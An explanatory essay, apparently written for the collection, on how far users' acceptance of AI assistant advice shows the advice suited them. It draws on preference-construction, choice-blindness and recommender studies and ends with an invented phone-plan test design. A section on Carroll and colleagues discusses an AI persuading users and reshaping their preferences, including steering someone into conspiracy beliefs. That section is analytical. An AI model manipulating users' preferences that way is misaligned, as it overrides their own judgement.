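A company that tried to calculate price-equivalents from its ordinary records would face the omitted variable problem twice, once for wording and once for price. It would not know why the assistant chose its wording, and it might have cut the prices of plans that customers disliked. Price cuts would then seem to attract fewer customers than they really did, so every cue would seem equivalent to a larger price cut than it was.

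### What conversation logs leave out

Chat logs contain more than clicks, but they don't contain a measure of fit. The two collections that Biswas and Lin studied don't record users' private doubts or outside checks, or whether users opened a source or later acted on an answer. Users would often have had to look elsewhere to check an answer, because about 32% of the answers appealed to research, experts or another authority, but only 1.3% included a web address.

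The effect of wording is also hard to isolate in the logs. After answers that expressed uncertainty, the ratio of users who asked for support to users who simply continued was 10% higher than after other answers, allowing for topic, length, model and several other differences. The corresponding ratio for users who disputed the answer was 4% higher. These differences are much smaller than the 80-point gap between strong and weak wording in the trivia game, and even they may not be caused by wording. Assistants may hedge mostly when a question is hard, and users may question those answers because they would seem doubtful even without the hedge. Without a measure of how good each answer was, researchers can't use the logs to separate the effect of hedging from the effect of answer quality.

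Users also differ in how readily they question the answers they get. Someone who had just questioned one answer was about 25 percentage points more likely to question the next. When Biswas and Lin compared replies within the same conversation, most of this association disappeared, though how much remained depended on the method. A company comparing two assistants used by different people could therefore conclude that one gives better suggestions when its users are just more trusting.

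Other signs of approval have similar gaps. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that people may copy a good factual answer but rarely copy a reply in casual conversation, however much they like it. Usage records also miss much of the evidence about whether advice was good, because it is offline. Steinhardt and Evans describe a student whose online records show that she read course notes most days, but probably not that she passed the exam and got an internship as a result. A phone company's chat logs would show that a customer accepted plan A because of its rural coverage, but not whether she could make a call from her parents' house.

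## What if the advice changes what a person wants?

Suppose a phone customer has never thought about roaming. The assistant spends ten minutes explaining why it matters, she accepts plan A, and a month later she would not give it up. Methods that remove the effect of presentation from her choice assume that she had a preference before the conversation and that the conversation did not change it. Experiments give reason to doubt both assumptions. People seem to form many preferences while choosing, and seeing a predicted rating or holding a false belief about an earlier choice can change what they say they like. Researchers disagree about which preference should count in such cases.

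### Preferences formed while choosing

The idea that people often construct preferences when asked, instead of recalling ones they already have, comes largely from experiments on gambling. In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic describes one that he and Sarah Lichtenstein ran on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. Gamblers considered pairs of bets such as this one, with chips worth 25 cents each.

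| | Win | Lose |
|---|---|---|
| Likely win | 12 chips (11 chances in 12) | 24 chips (1 in 12) |
| Long shot | 79 chips (2 in 12) | 5 chips (10 in 12) |

Both bets are worth nine chips on average, and gamblers chose them about equally often. But when they named the lowest price they would accept for each bet, they asked more for the long shot about 88% of the time. Even among those who had chosen the likely win, 87% asked more for the long shot. People seem to focus on the amounts of money when they name a price and on the odds when they choose.

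Economists tried to eliminate these reversals by raising the stakes, putting the money on the desk in front of participants, and running the sessions themselves in case psychologists were influencing people's behavior. The reversals disappeared only in markets with repetition, feedback, and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

Slovic describes another study with the same pattern, in which 41% of people chose cleaner air over a better computer but put a higher cash value on the computer. If a phone company asked some customers to pick a plan and others to say what each plan was worth to them, it might get two different rankings, with no obvious reason to call either one the true preference.

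Slovic expects people to construct preferences mainly when options are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs or surgical treatments. People often want advice about these decisions. He cites the philosopher MacLean, who argues that a doctor explaining treatments helps construct the patient's preferences and should do so consciously, without dominating. According to the publisher's summary of a later book that Lichtenstein and Slovic edited, people build preferences from whatever cues are available, even misleading ones. The word "definitely" in an assistant's advice would be one of those cues.

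Some constructed preferences don't last. In two experiments by Simon and colleagues (2008), preferences that had shifted while people were making a decision returned to their starting point, within a week in one and within 15 minutes in the other. A customer's enthusiasm when she accepts may therefore be weak evidence of what she will want next month.

### Ratings that follow the prediction

Film and shopping sites often show a user a prediction of how much she will like something, then ask her to rate it. *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2013) tested whether the prediction affects the rating. In the first experiment, about 200 people watched the same episode of a little-known comedy. The researchers showed some of them a made-up rating and presented it as a personal prediction.

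| Prediction shown | Average rating out of 5 |
|---|---|
| 4.5, before watching | 3.48 |
| 4.5, after watching | 3.43 |
| None | 3.22 |
| 1.5, after watching | 2.88 |
| 1.5, before watching | 2.78 |

The second experiment used a real recommender's predictions, which the researchers raised or lowered by 1.5 points for some viewers. People who saw a raised prediction rated their show about half a point higher, relative to the original prediction, than people who saw a lowered one. In the third experiment, 61 people rated jokes, and their ratings moved by an average of 0.35 points for every point the researchers had added to or subtracted from the predictions.

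It is less clear that the prediction changed how much people enjoyed the comedy. It had about the same effect on ratings when people saw it after the episode, too late to change the experience of watching, so it probably influenced how they translated that experience into a rating. The effect nearly vanished when the researchers described the recommender as an early test version, so people were not just copying any number they saw. They may have treated the prediction as evidence about their own taste, much as they would defer to an adviser on a question of fact.

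Either way, the rating partly reflects the recommendation itself. *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* warns that such ratings also contaminate the data used for future recommendations.

### Defending a choice one did not make

People can also be wrong about what they chose. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. The researchers sometimes used a card trick to hand over the rejected face, then asked people why they had chosen it. Most of the time, people did not notice the swap and explained why they preferred a face they had turned down. The researchers call this choice blindness. Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010), in *Magic at the marketplace*, secretly switched jams and teas after supermarket shoppers had picked a favourite,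 and found choice blindness there too.

A customer's explanation of why she accepted plan A is therefore weak evidence that those were her reasons at the time. It is harder to establish whether believing that she chose plan A makes her like it more.

Since the 1950s, psychologists have studied this by having people rate several items, choose between two with similar ratings, and rate everything again. The chosen item's rating usually goes up and the rejected one's goes down. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013), in *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, explain why Chen and Risen think this result doesn't prove that choosing changes what people like. Suppose someone's stable liking is 6 for one painting and 5 for another, but she is distracted at first and rates both 5.5. She then chooses the painting she likes better, and her second ratings are 6 and 5. Choosing seems to have created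 the gap, although her liking never changed.

Chen and Risen tested this objection by moving the choice to after both rounds of ratings. The ratings spread apart just as much, although a choice can't affect ratings already given. A phone company could make the same mistake by asking customers to rate plan A before and after they accept it. Ratings might rise among those who accepted only because they were the customers who liked the plan all along.

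The card trick avoids the problem because the experimenter controls which face people believe they chose. In the 2013 experiment, 40 people, mostly students, chose between paired faces, explained and rated their choices, and later chose from the same pairs again without any tricks.

| | No swap | Swap |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the same face the second time | 93% | 57% |
| Final rating of the first choice minus the other face, on a ten-point scale | 1.2 | 0.2 |

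When people had not noticed the swap, they repeated their original choice only 44% of the time, so in more than half of these cases they now preferred the face they had rejected. Part of the difference between noticed and unnoticed swaps may arise because people with weak preferences are less likely to notice. The comparison in the table avoids this problem because it includes every swap, noticed or not.

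Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *The right face at the wrong place*, found that people rejected outcomes they wanted if they had reached them through an incorrect action, and that this changed their later preferences. So both accepting and refusing an outcome can shape a preference. But in the 2013 experiment, the second choice came in the same session as the first, and little depended on it. Someone who lives with a phone plan for a year has far more experience to draw on, which could strengthen or weaken a preference that came from advice.

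### When going against advice has a cost

Advice can also change what a person wants by making it more unpleasant to be wrong after rejecting it. A doctor who skips a test that the software recommended may face a lawsuit if the patient turns out to be ill. A customer who ignores the assistant and picks badly may just blame herself. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models this as an extra penalty that a person bears only when she goes against a recommendation and is wrong.

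Suppose a customer is choosing between a large and a small data plan. The large plan wastes 10 euros if she doesn't need the data, and the small one costs her 40 euros in extra charges if she does. She should take the small plan if her chance of running out is no higher than

cost of an unneeded large plan ÷ (cost of an unneeded large plan + cost of running out) = 10 ÷ (10 + 40) = 20%

Suppose a mistake feels twice as bad to her when she has made it against advice. If the assistant recommends the large plan, running out on the small one feels like losing 80 euros, so she will take the small plan only if her chance of running out is below about 11%. If it recommends the small plan, buying a large plan she doesn't need feels like wasting 20 euros, so she will take the small plan if that chance is below about 33%. Anyone whose chance of running out is between 11% and 33%, after allowing for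 what the recommendation told her, will take whichever plan the assistant recommends.

McLaughlin and Spiess prove that people follow recommendations more as this extra penalty grows, and that their decisions get worse because they make less use of what only they know. A recommendation can be worse than none if the adviser knows much less than the person does. The remedy in the model is for the adviser to give fewer of the recommendations that people are most afraid to ignore.

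This result depends on McLaughlin and Spiess measuring decisions by the 10 and 40 euros and not counting how bad a mistake feels. If the regret is real and lasting, the customer has some reason to avoid it, even though she would not have faced it without the advice. The model therefore does not clearly separate a frame, which leaves preferences unchanged, from a recommendation that changes how much she minds an outcome.

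Withholding advice in uncertain cases can help, even though it removes information. In one of their examples, adapted here to phone plans, the customer and the assistant each have one piece of evidence, a score from 0 to 1. The chance that the small plan won't meet her needs is the average of the two scores. Wrongly taking the small plan is as bad as wrongly rejecting it, so she should take it whenever the average is below a half.

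Suppose the assistant's score is 0.51, which slightly favours the large plan. She should still take the small one if her own score is below 0.49. But if a mistake against the advice feels three times as bad, she will take the small plan only if the average of the two scores is at most 0.25. The assistant's score alone brings the average to at least 0.255, so she takes the large plan whatever her own score is. If her score is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, she is wrong 49% of the time. If the assistant gives no advice and she assumes its score is about 0.5, she goes by her own evidence and is wrong only 1% of the time.

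Withholding advice does so little harm here because a score near one half gives her almost no information. When the assistant is nearly sure, its advice is much more informative, and withholding it would do more harm. The earlier experiment in which an AI sometimes gave no financial advice does not test this prediction, since the researchers chose those cases at random. McLaughlin and Spiess do cite evidence that recommendations changed how American judges weighed risks when setting bail, which fits their model.

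### Which preference should count?

Suppose a woman spends her Saturdays watching films. An AI assistant talks her into trying birdwatching, which she expects to find dull. After the first outing, she loves it. Did the assistant give her good advice?

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compares eight rules for judging an AI that can influence its user's preferences. The following table applies four of them to an invented example covering ten of a user's Saturdays. At first, she would score a Saturday of films at 6 and one of birdwatching at 2. After her first birdwatching outing, she scores birdwatching at 9.

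| Preferences that count | Total if persuaded | Total if left alone | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those she had before the advice | 20 | 60 | Leave her alone |
| Those she has at the end | 90 | 60 | Persuade her |
| Those she has on each Saturday | 83 | 60 | Persuade her |
| The same, but looking only one Saturday ahead | 2 | 6 | Leave her alone |

The 83 comes from one dull Saturday at 2 and nine Saturdays at 9. By this rule, persuasion gives the higher total if the assistant counts three or more Saturdays, so the verdict depends on how far ahead it looks. The totals also assume that a 6 from the film lover and a 9 from the birdwatcher are on the same scale, which nobody can check.

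Counting only a person's earlier preferences prevents the assistant from manufacturing evidence of its own success, but it also means treating every taste that someone else talked her into as a mistake. It can also lock people into the preferences they have when the assistant first meets them. Carroll and colleagues describe Bob, who would rather not see conspiracy theories but would want them constantly if he came to believe them. If an assistant first meets Bob when he is already a believer, following this rule means keeping him one. An assistant following the rule may still change what a person wants. Derek, an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that counted only his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

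The woman may also have had a preference about whether her wants should change. If she had asked the assistant to find her something new to love, persuading her would have served a preference she already held. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their rules cannot directly represent such preferences.

If we judge by her later preferences, the birdwatching is a clear success. The same standard would also justify turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist, since he ends up wanting more. If we replaced birdwatching with online betting and kept the scores the same, the verdicts in the table would not change. Most people would judge the two cases differently, so something besides her satisfaction must matter to them. Carroll and colleagues likewise note that changing the story in their own examples, without changing the mathematics, can make an influence seem welcome or sinister.

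We could ask what she would endorse if she knew what both kinds of Saturday are like, how the assistant persuaded her and what it left out. She would probably approve of the birdwatching, and a gambler with the same knowledge would probably not approve of the betting. This test seems to me the most convincing way to treat the two cases, but it is the hardest to apply.

 Someone has to decide which facts she should know and how much weight an imagined verdict deserves against her real ones.

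### Is there a preference underneath?

The economists Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden raised a deeper objection in 2016. Much of behavioural economics tries to work out what people would choose if they reasoned without error, which they call "preference purification". They argue that this assumes a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and that psychology gives no reason to think such an agent exists. A cafeteria customer may want cake when the cake is at the front and fruit when the fruit is. She need not have made any mistake in reasoning, so correcting her mistakes would not reveal which she "really" prefers.

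The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied that purifying preferences does not require belief in an inner agent. Economists can ask what someone would choose if she were not making a particular error, and treat the answer as fallible evidence of what is good for her. This reply works best for errors of fact. The diner who mistook wasabi for avocado cream, for example, would plainly have chosen differently had she known. The reply works less well for the cafeteria, where there is no false belief to correct.

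The objection also affects some methods more than others. Goldin and Reck can say what consistent choosers picked without a theory of an inner self, but they need one to say what everyone else would prefer.

If there is no underlying preference, advice must be judged by some other standard. Sugden has proposed judging arrangements by the opportunities they give people, whatever they turn out to want. By that standard, the assistant did well if it added birdwatching to the woman's options and left her free to go back to films. However, the gambler may be free to stop too. Slovic emphasises the process, which should be transparent, logical and free of arbitrariness. That would favour an assistant that described the early mornings honestly over one that invented a birdwatching craze, even if the woman ended up equally happy with birdwatching either way.

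Carroll and colleagues suggest a more cautious rule, under which an AI may influence someone only if the result is at least as good as being left alone, judged by every set of preferences she could come to have. This would rule out the conspiracy theories, but also the birdwatching, because the film lover objects to it. In many situations, an assistant following the rule would have to do nothing. Carroll and colleagues conclude that there may be no neat solution, but note that people manage to help one another in acceptable ways without one.

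Whichever position is right, timing matters when acceptance is used as evidence of preference. The woman still preferred films when she agreed to go birdwatching. A company that recorded her acceptance as a sign of an existing taste would be wrong about what she wanted that day. It would still predict her following Saturdays correctly, because its advice had changed what she wanted.

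## Which other measurements show whether accepted advice suited the person?

A company can learn most about whether accepted plans suit its customers by comparing customers who got advice with similar customers who did not, and asking both groups some months later how their plans worked out. Asking people whether they followed the advice, or asking soon afterwards whether they are satisfied, is much less informative. In a large British trial, most people said they had followed an AI's advice about a personal problem, but most of the control group, who had only talked about hobbies, also said they had followed advice.

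### A British trial of personal advice

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025) reports a trial that the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, ran in July 2025. The 2,302 participants, broadly representative of British adults, each talked with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group of about a ninth of the participants discussed a hobby or interest. About 95% of all participants returned two to three weeks later to answer more questions.

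Of those who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6% said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group. Giving the model personal information about a random half of the people with problems, such as their age and questionnaire answers, raised the share who said they followed the advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. People were about as likely to report following advice with serious consequences as advice with trivial ones.

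The control group's 59.5% is a reason to be cautious about self-reports. Some of these people probably did follow advice, because the model gave it in roughly two of every five replies even in chats about hobbies, and suggestions such as trying a new board game are easy to follow. But some participants may have already planned to do what the model suggested, and others may have misremembered or given the answer they thought the researchers wanted, and the trial cannot separate these explanations.

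The difference between the two figures also doesn't show that advice changed what 16% of people did, because the two groups got different advice. Researchers could make a better comparison by asking people who never received a particular suggestion whether they had done what it recommended anyway.

The researchers combined answers to 90 questions about mood, sleep, work and social life into one well-being score. Immediately after the chat, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower than the control group. By the follow-up, this gap had disappeared (estimate −0.02, interval −0.07 to 0.04). People who said they had followed advice about a problem had gained 0.11 more by then than those who had not. The control group showed a similar difference, so the difference may only reflect the kind of person who follows advice or says they did.

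People may have wanted the advice despite this result. Good advice can help someone do something she wants to do, such as ask for a pay rise, care for a parent or end a friendship, without making her happier three weeks later. A phone plan that saves four euros a month can suit a customer without noticeably affecting her wellbeing. The trial also compared advice about problems with a pleasant chat that included some advice, so it does not show how people would have fared without any conversation.

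People whose chatbot had personal information about them followed its advice more often and scored slightly higher on well-being at the follow-up (by 0.05) than those whose chatbot did not. Better advice is a more plausible explanation when a change to an assistant raises both acceptance and a separate measure of how people are doing than when it raises acceptance alone. But both effects were small, and both measures were self-reports from the same people.

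### Asking for a choice before giving advice

A customer who accepts plan A might have chosen it without the advice. If the company asks her to pick a plan before showing her any advice, it can tell whether she changed her mind. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) measures the "switch fraction", the share of cases in which people change their first answer to match the AI's. An assistant with an acceptance rate of 60% and a switch fraction of 5% is mostly recommending what its users had already chosen.

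It also helps to ask the customer how sure she is of her own plan. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analysed 206 cases in which a person's first answer differed from an AI's. Each extra point of confidence in that first answer, on a five-point scale, went with 42% lower odds of adopting the AI's answer. Someone with an even chance of switching would have had about a 37% chance if she had been one point surer. It is therefore unusual for a customer to abandon a plan she was sure about, and when one does, the company should check whether the assistant informed her or misled her.

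Recording a person's choice before they see the advice cannot show whether the advice improved it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathology assessments, participants gave an AI's advice an average weight of 0.51. They moved towards the advice whether it made their first assessment better or worse.

The first choice may also be a poor guide to what the customer wants. She may know little about the plans, or she may stick with her first answer to seem consistent. The company should let her say "I don't know", since people rarely say so once an AI has offered an answer. It should also ask about her own needs. Wang and colleagues had people judge products for a friend so that their own budgets and needs would matter less. That was sensible for studying influence, but whether advice suits someone depends on those budgets and needs.

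### Comparing with people who got no advice

A comparison group that gets no advice shows how many people would have chosen the recommended option anyway. Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022), in *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, ran such a comparison for six months with over 1,000 members of the film site MovieLens. They randomly divided the 750 films that the site rated highest for each member into three groups. The site could recommend films from the first group, only asked the member about films from the second, and did neither with the third.

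Members watched 1.2% of the films that the site held back, about 1.4% of those it only asked them about, and about 3% of those it could recommend. By the formula for the reverse persuasion rate, members would have left unwatched about 60% of the recommended films they watched if the site had held those films back. Asking alone raised viewing slightly, which suggests that measuring people's opinions can change what they do.

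Much of the recommendations' effect seems to have come from informing members, not just nudging them. A recommendation made members more likely to open the film's details page. It also moved their expectations closer to the site's prediction when they had been unsure about the film.

*Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) studied products on Amazon that had a sudden surge of visitors. The recommendations shown with those products caused only about a quarter of the clicks they received. The shoppers who made the other clicks would probably have found the recommended products another way.

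Wolczynski and colleagues found that withholding advice now and then can make some people more receptive to later advice. A company should therefore withhold advice from some customers throughout the test, rather than from every customer now and then. MovieLens could vary the films each member saw because members would not notice a film missing from their recommendations.

Comparison with a group that received no advice can also reveal needs that the advice left out. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, asked 300 people to plan four events, such as a dinner party and a camping trip. About half of them, chosen at random, saw a GPT-4 plan for two of the events. The researchers had secretly removed three important steps from each plan. People who saw these plans covered more of the steps in a model answer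 than people who planned alone (56% versus 44%), but fewer of the removed steps (18% versus 25%). A high acceptance rate would not have shown that some people left out steps they would otherwise have thought of.

### Confidence and satisfaction afterwards

In the same experiment, people whose plans followed the AI's more closely were more confident afterwards in both the AI and their own planning, even after the researchers adjusted for their initial confidence. So if a customer who accepted plan A says she feels sure about her choice, that may only be evidence that she relied on the assistant.

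Colombatto and colleagues also conclude, on thin evidence, that getting advice raises people's confidence in themselves. Randomly assigning advice raised confidence in the AI, but average self-confidence was about the same with and without advice. Their conclusion rests on a barely significant difference in how strongly earlier self-confidence predicted later self-confidence. In the first experiment, where 200 people could choose whether to see the AI's plan, self-confidence rose more among those who chose not to.

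A person's confidence is weak evidence that the advice suited them. In the second experiment, people's self-confidence after planning had no clear relationship with how complete their plans were.

Unlike an acceptance rate, satisfaction scores can identify customers who accepted a plan reluctantly. But a score given straight after the advice may reflect a pleasant chat. This probably happened with the readers whom an assistant steered towards randomly chosen books. In the British trial, people rated how much better the advice made them feel on a five-point scale. Those who followed the advice rated it about one point higher than those who did not, and the gap was the same for advice about hobbies as for advice about personal problems.

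The stated source of advice can affect these answers too. In *Guidance Source Matters* (2025), which studied people preparing and analysing data, participants felt more regret about relying on guidance when told it came from an AI than when told it came from an expert or a group of analysts. A company that replaces its human advisers with AI might therefore see more regret even if its recommendations are just as good.

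### Requiring a decision and a reason

If a company pre-selects nothing and makes customers answer yes or no, customers can no longer accept a plan by doing nothing, but they can still say yes without thinking. *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) tested whether asking for a reason helps. Students in a data science course wrote a short research proposal and got eight suggestions for improving it from GPT-4.1. The researchers had instructed the model to make four sound and four flawed. One flawed suggestion cited an invented theory, and another recommended irrelevant data.

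In the main comparison, 65 students accepted or rejected each suggestion separately, and 64 also had to write a brief reason for each decision. The last three rows of the table are calculated from the first two.

| | Decision only | Decision and reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% |
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
| All suggestions accepted | 73% | about 64% |
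| Acceptances that were of sound suggestions | 55% | 68% |
| Rejections that were of flawed suggestions | 65% | 81% |

Asking for reasons lowered the acceptance rate but made both acceptances and rejections better evidence of quality. A company that compared the two versions by acceptance rate alone would choose the worse one, which didn't ask for reasons.

Having students decide on each suggestion separately did not seem to be enough to stop them from accepting everything. Of those who decided separately without giving reasons, 31% accepted all eight suggestions, compared with 32% of a group that could accept the whole list at once. Among students who had to give reasons, 16% accepted all eight, though the difference from 31% was not quite statistically significant.

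Students often gave shallow reasons, such as "it's reasonable". Many were right to reject the invented theory but did so because it did not support their argument, and only 14 questioned whether it was true. Being asked for a reason may also have made students suspicious or slowed them down. Tao and colleagues think suspicion alone is an unlikely explanation, because students accepted the sound suggestions as often as before.

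The experiment tested whether students could spot errors, not whether the suggestions matched their aims. The researchers analysed students' reasons only for the flawed suggestions, because a sound suggestion might still not suit a particular writer. Half of the suggestions were flawed, far more than in ordinary use, so the difference between the groups is more informative than the acceptance rates. Having to write a reason might reveal that a phone customer's plan breaks one of her requirements, but it would help less if the assistant had already given her a persuasive reason to repeat.

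### Asking again later

A later rating can reflect what happened when the person used the advice. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that prompts people to rate a chatbot conversation, then prompts them again when they open a related email, such as a booking confirmation. Over two weeks, the extension recorded 182 conversations by eight people, who rated 71 of them twice, about 44 hours apart on average.

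Trust ratings changed in 40 of the 71 cases, falling in 32 and rising in eight. The average drop was 0.38 points on a five-point scale. Relevance ratings changed even more often, but in both directions. With so few people, only the fall in trust was statistically significant, and it barely met the threshold.

In interviews, participants described problems that had changed their minds about AI advice and that an immediate rating would have missed. One had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then learned that the employer had repealed it. Another cooked an AI's recipe, had to look for help on YouTube, and found the meal disappointing.

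Later ratings have their own distortions. One participant said the repeated questions had made her more critical of the chatbot, so some of the fall in trust may have come from the study itself. People also forget what they asked, so the extension shows them the original conversation. Matching conversations to emails requires access to private data, and it misses people who ignored the advice and so received no related email. Gebreegziabher and colleagues keep browsing records on the user's computer unless the user agrees to share them for a particular period.

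Waiting also cannot show whether another option would have been better. A customer may be happy with plan A because she never tried plan B, or because the assistant changed what she wanted. She may be unhappy because of bad luck, such as an unexpected trip abroad, even if the advice was sensible when she received it.

### Returns and reversals

Customers who cancel or switch plans give stronger evidence that a plan didn't suit them than customers who only complain, because they took the trouble to act. But many others keep a plan they like less than an alternative because switching takes effort, as with any default. Free, one-click switching would remove most of that effort.

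Phone customers should also be able to exchange one plan for another, unlike the eBook readers, who could only keep their book or take a dollar. The company should compare how often customers switch with and without advice, because people leave good plans for reasons such as losing a job.

Writing assistants can measure how much accepted text remains in the final draft. This excludes sentences that a user accepted but soon deleted, but still counts those she disliked and didn't bother to change.

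### A design for one product team

Suppose the team behind the phone company's assistant wants to know how well a customer's acceptance of a recommended plan shows that the plan suits them. The team could run a test with 6,000 customers who are looking for a plan, combining a choice made before advice, a group that gets no advice and a delayed rating.

1. Every customer first picks a plan or says "I don't know". This takes about 20 seconds.
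2. The assistant works out a recommendation for everyone, but shows it to only a random half. Both halves see the same table of prices and features, and then choose.
3. Three months later, the company asks every customer which plan she would choose now. It lists the plans in random order, does not mention the earlier recommendation, and lets her switch for free.

The team counts a plan as suitable if the customer would choose it again. These invented results are per 100 customers in each half.

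| First answer | Customers | Took the recommended plan, with advice | Took it without advice | Suitable plan, with advice | Suitable plan, without advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The recommended plan | 30 | 30 | 30 | 25 | 25 |
| Another plan | 45 | 12 | 1 | 33 | 32 |
| "I don't know" | 25 | 18 | 4 | 18 | 13 |
| All | 100 | 60 | 35 | 76 | 70 |

Of every 100 customers, 60 accept the recommended plan, but 35 would have taken it without seeing the advice. The advice therefore adds 25 acceptances, and it raises the number of customers with a suitable plan by six.

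Nearly all of that benefit went to customers who had no first choice. The advice moved 14 of them to the recommended plan and raised the number who would choose their plan again by five. Among customers who had first picked another plan, it moved 11 but raised the number who would choose their plan again by only one. The team could reasonably treat acceptances from undecided customers as partial evidence of fit. When a customer gives up her own choice, her acceptance is mostly evidence that the assistant influenced her.

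The first row helps check whether the assistant's praise made people like whatever plan they had. These customers took the same plan with or without advice, so if praise had this effect, more of them would be content in the advised half. The figures are equal, so they give no sign of this. The praise could still have affected customers who switched. A small extra group that skips the first question would show whether asking it changes how people respond to the advice.

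If 60% of customers answer the later question, the overall gain of six customers per 100 has a margin of error of about three. The gain of five among undecided customers would be clear, but the gain of one among those who had picked another plan could easily be due to chance. The team should also check that the two halves reply at similar rates, since unhappy customers may be less likely to answer.

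Answering the first question would take customers about 33 hours in total, and the later one would take 60 hours at a minute each. Asking for written reasons would take more time, since the students who had to write them often took several minutes to decide. The company would also have to keep each customer's answers linked to her account for three months, so it should ask permission and delete the link afterwards.

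Customers who get no advice lose the most. On these figures, about 180 of the 3,000 would spend three months on an unsuitable plan that the assistant could have helped them avoid. If a poor plan cost each of them five euros a month, they would lose 2,700 euros in total. The company could not tell which customers they were, but it could give everyone in the group a small credit and show them the recommendation at the end. It could also withhold advice from only 600 customers, which would harm about 36. The margin of error would then rise to about five customers per 100, and the team might not be able to tell whether the advice had helped.
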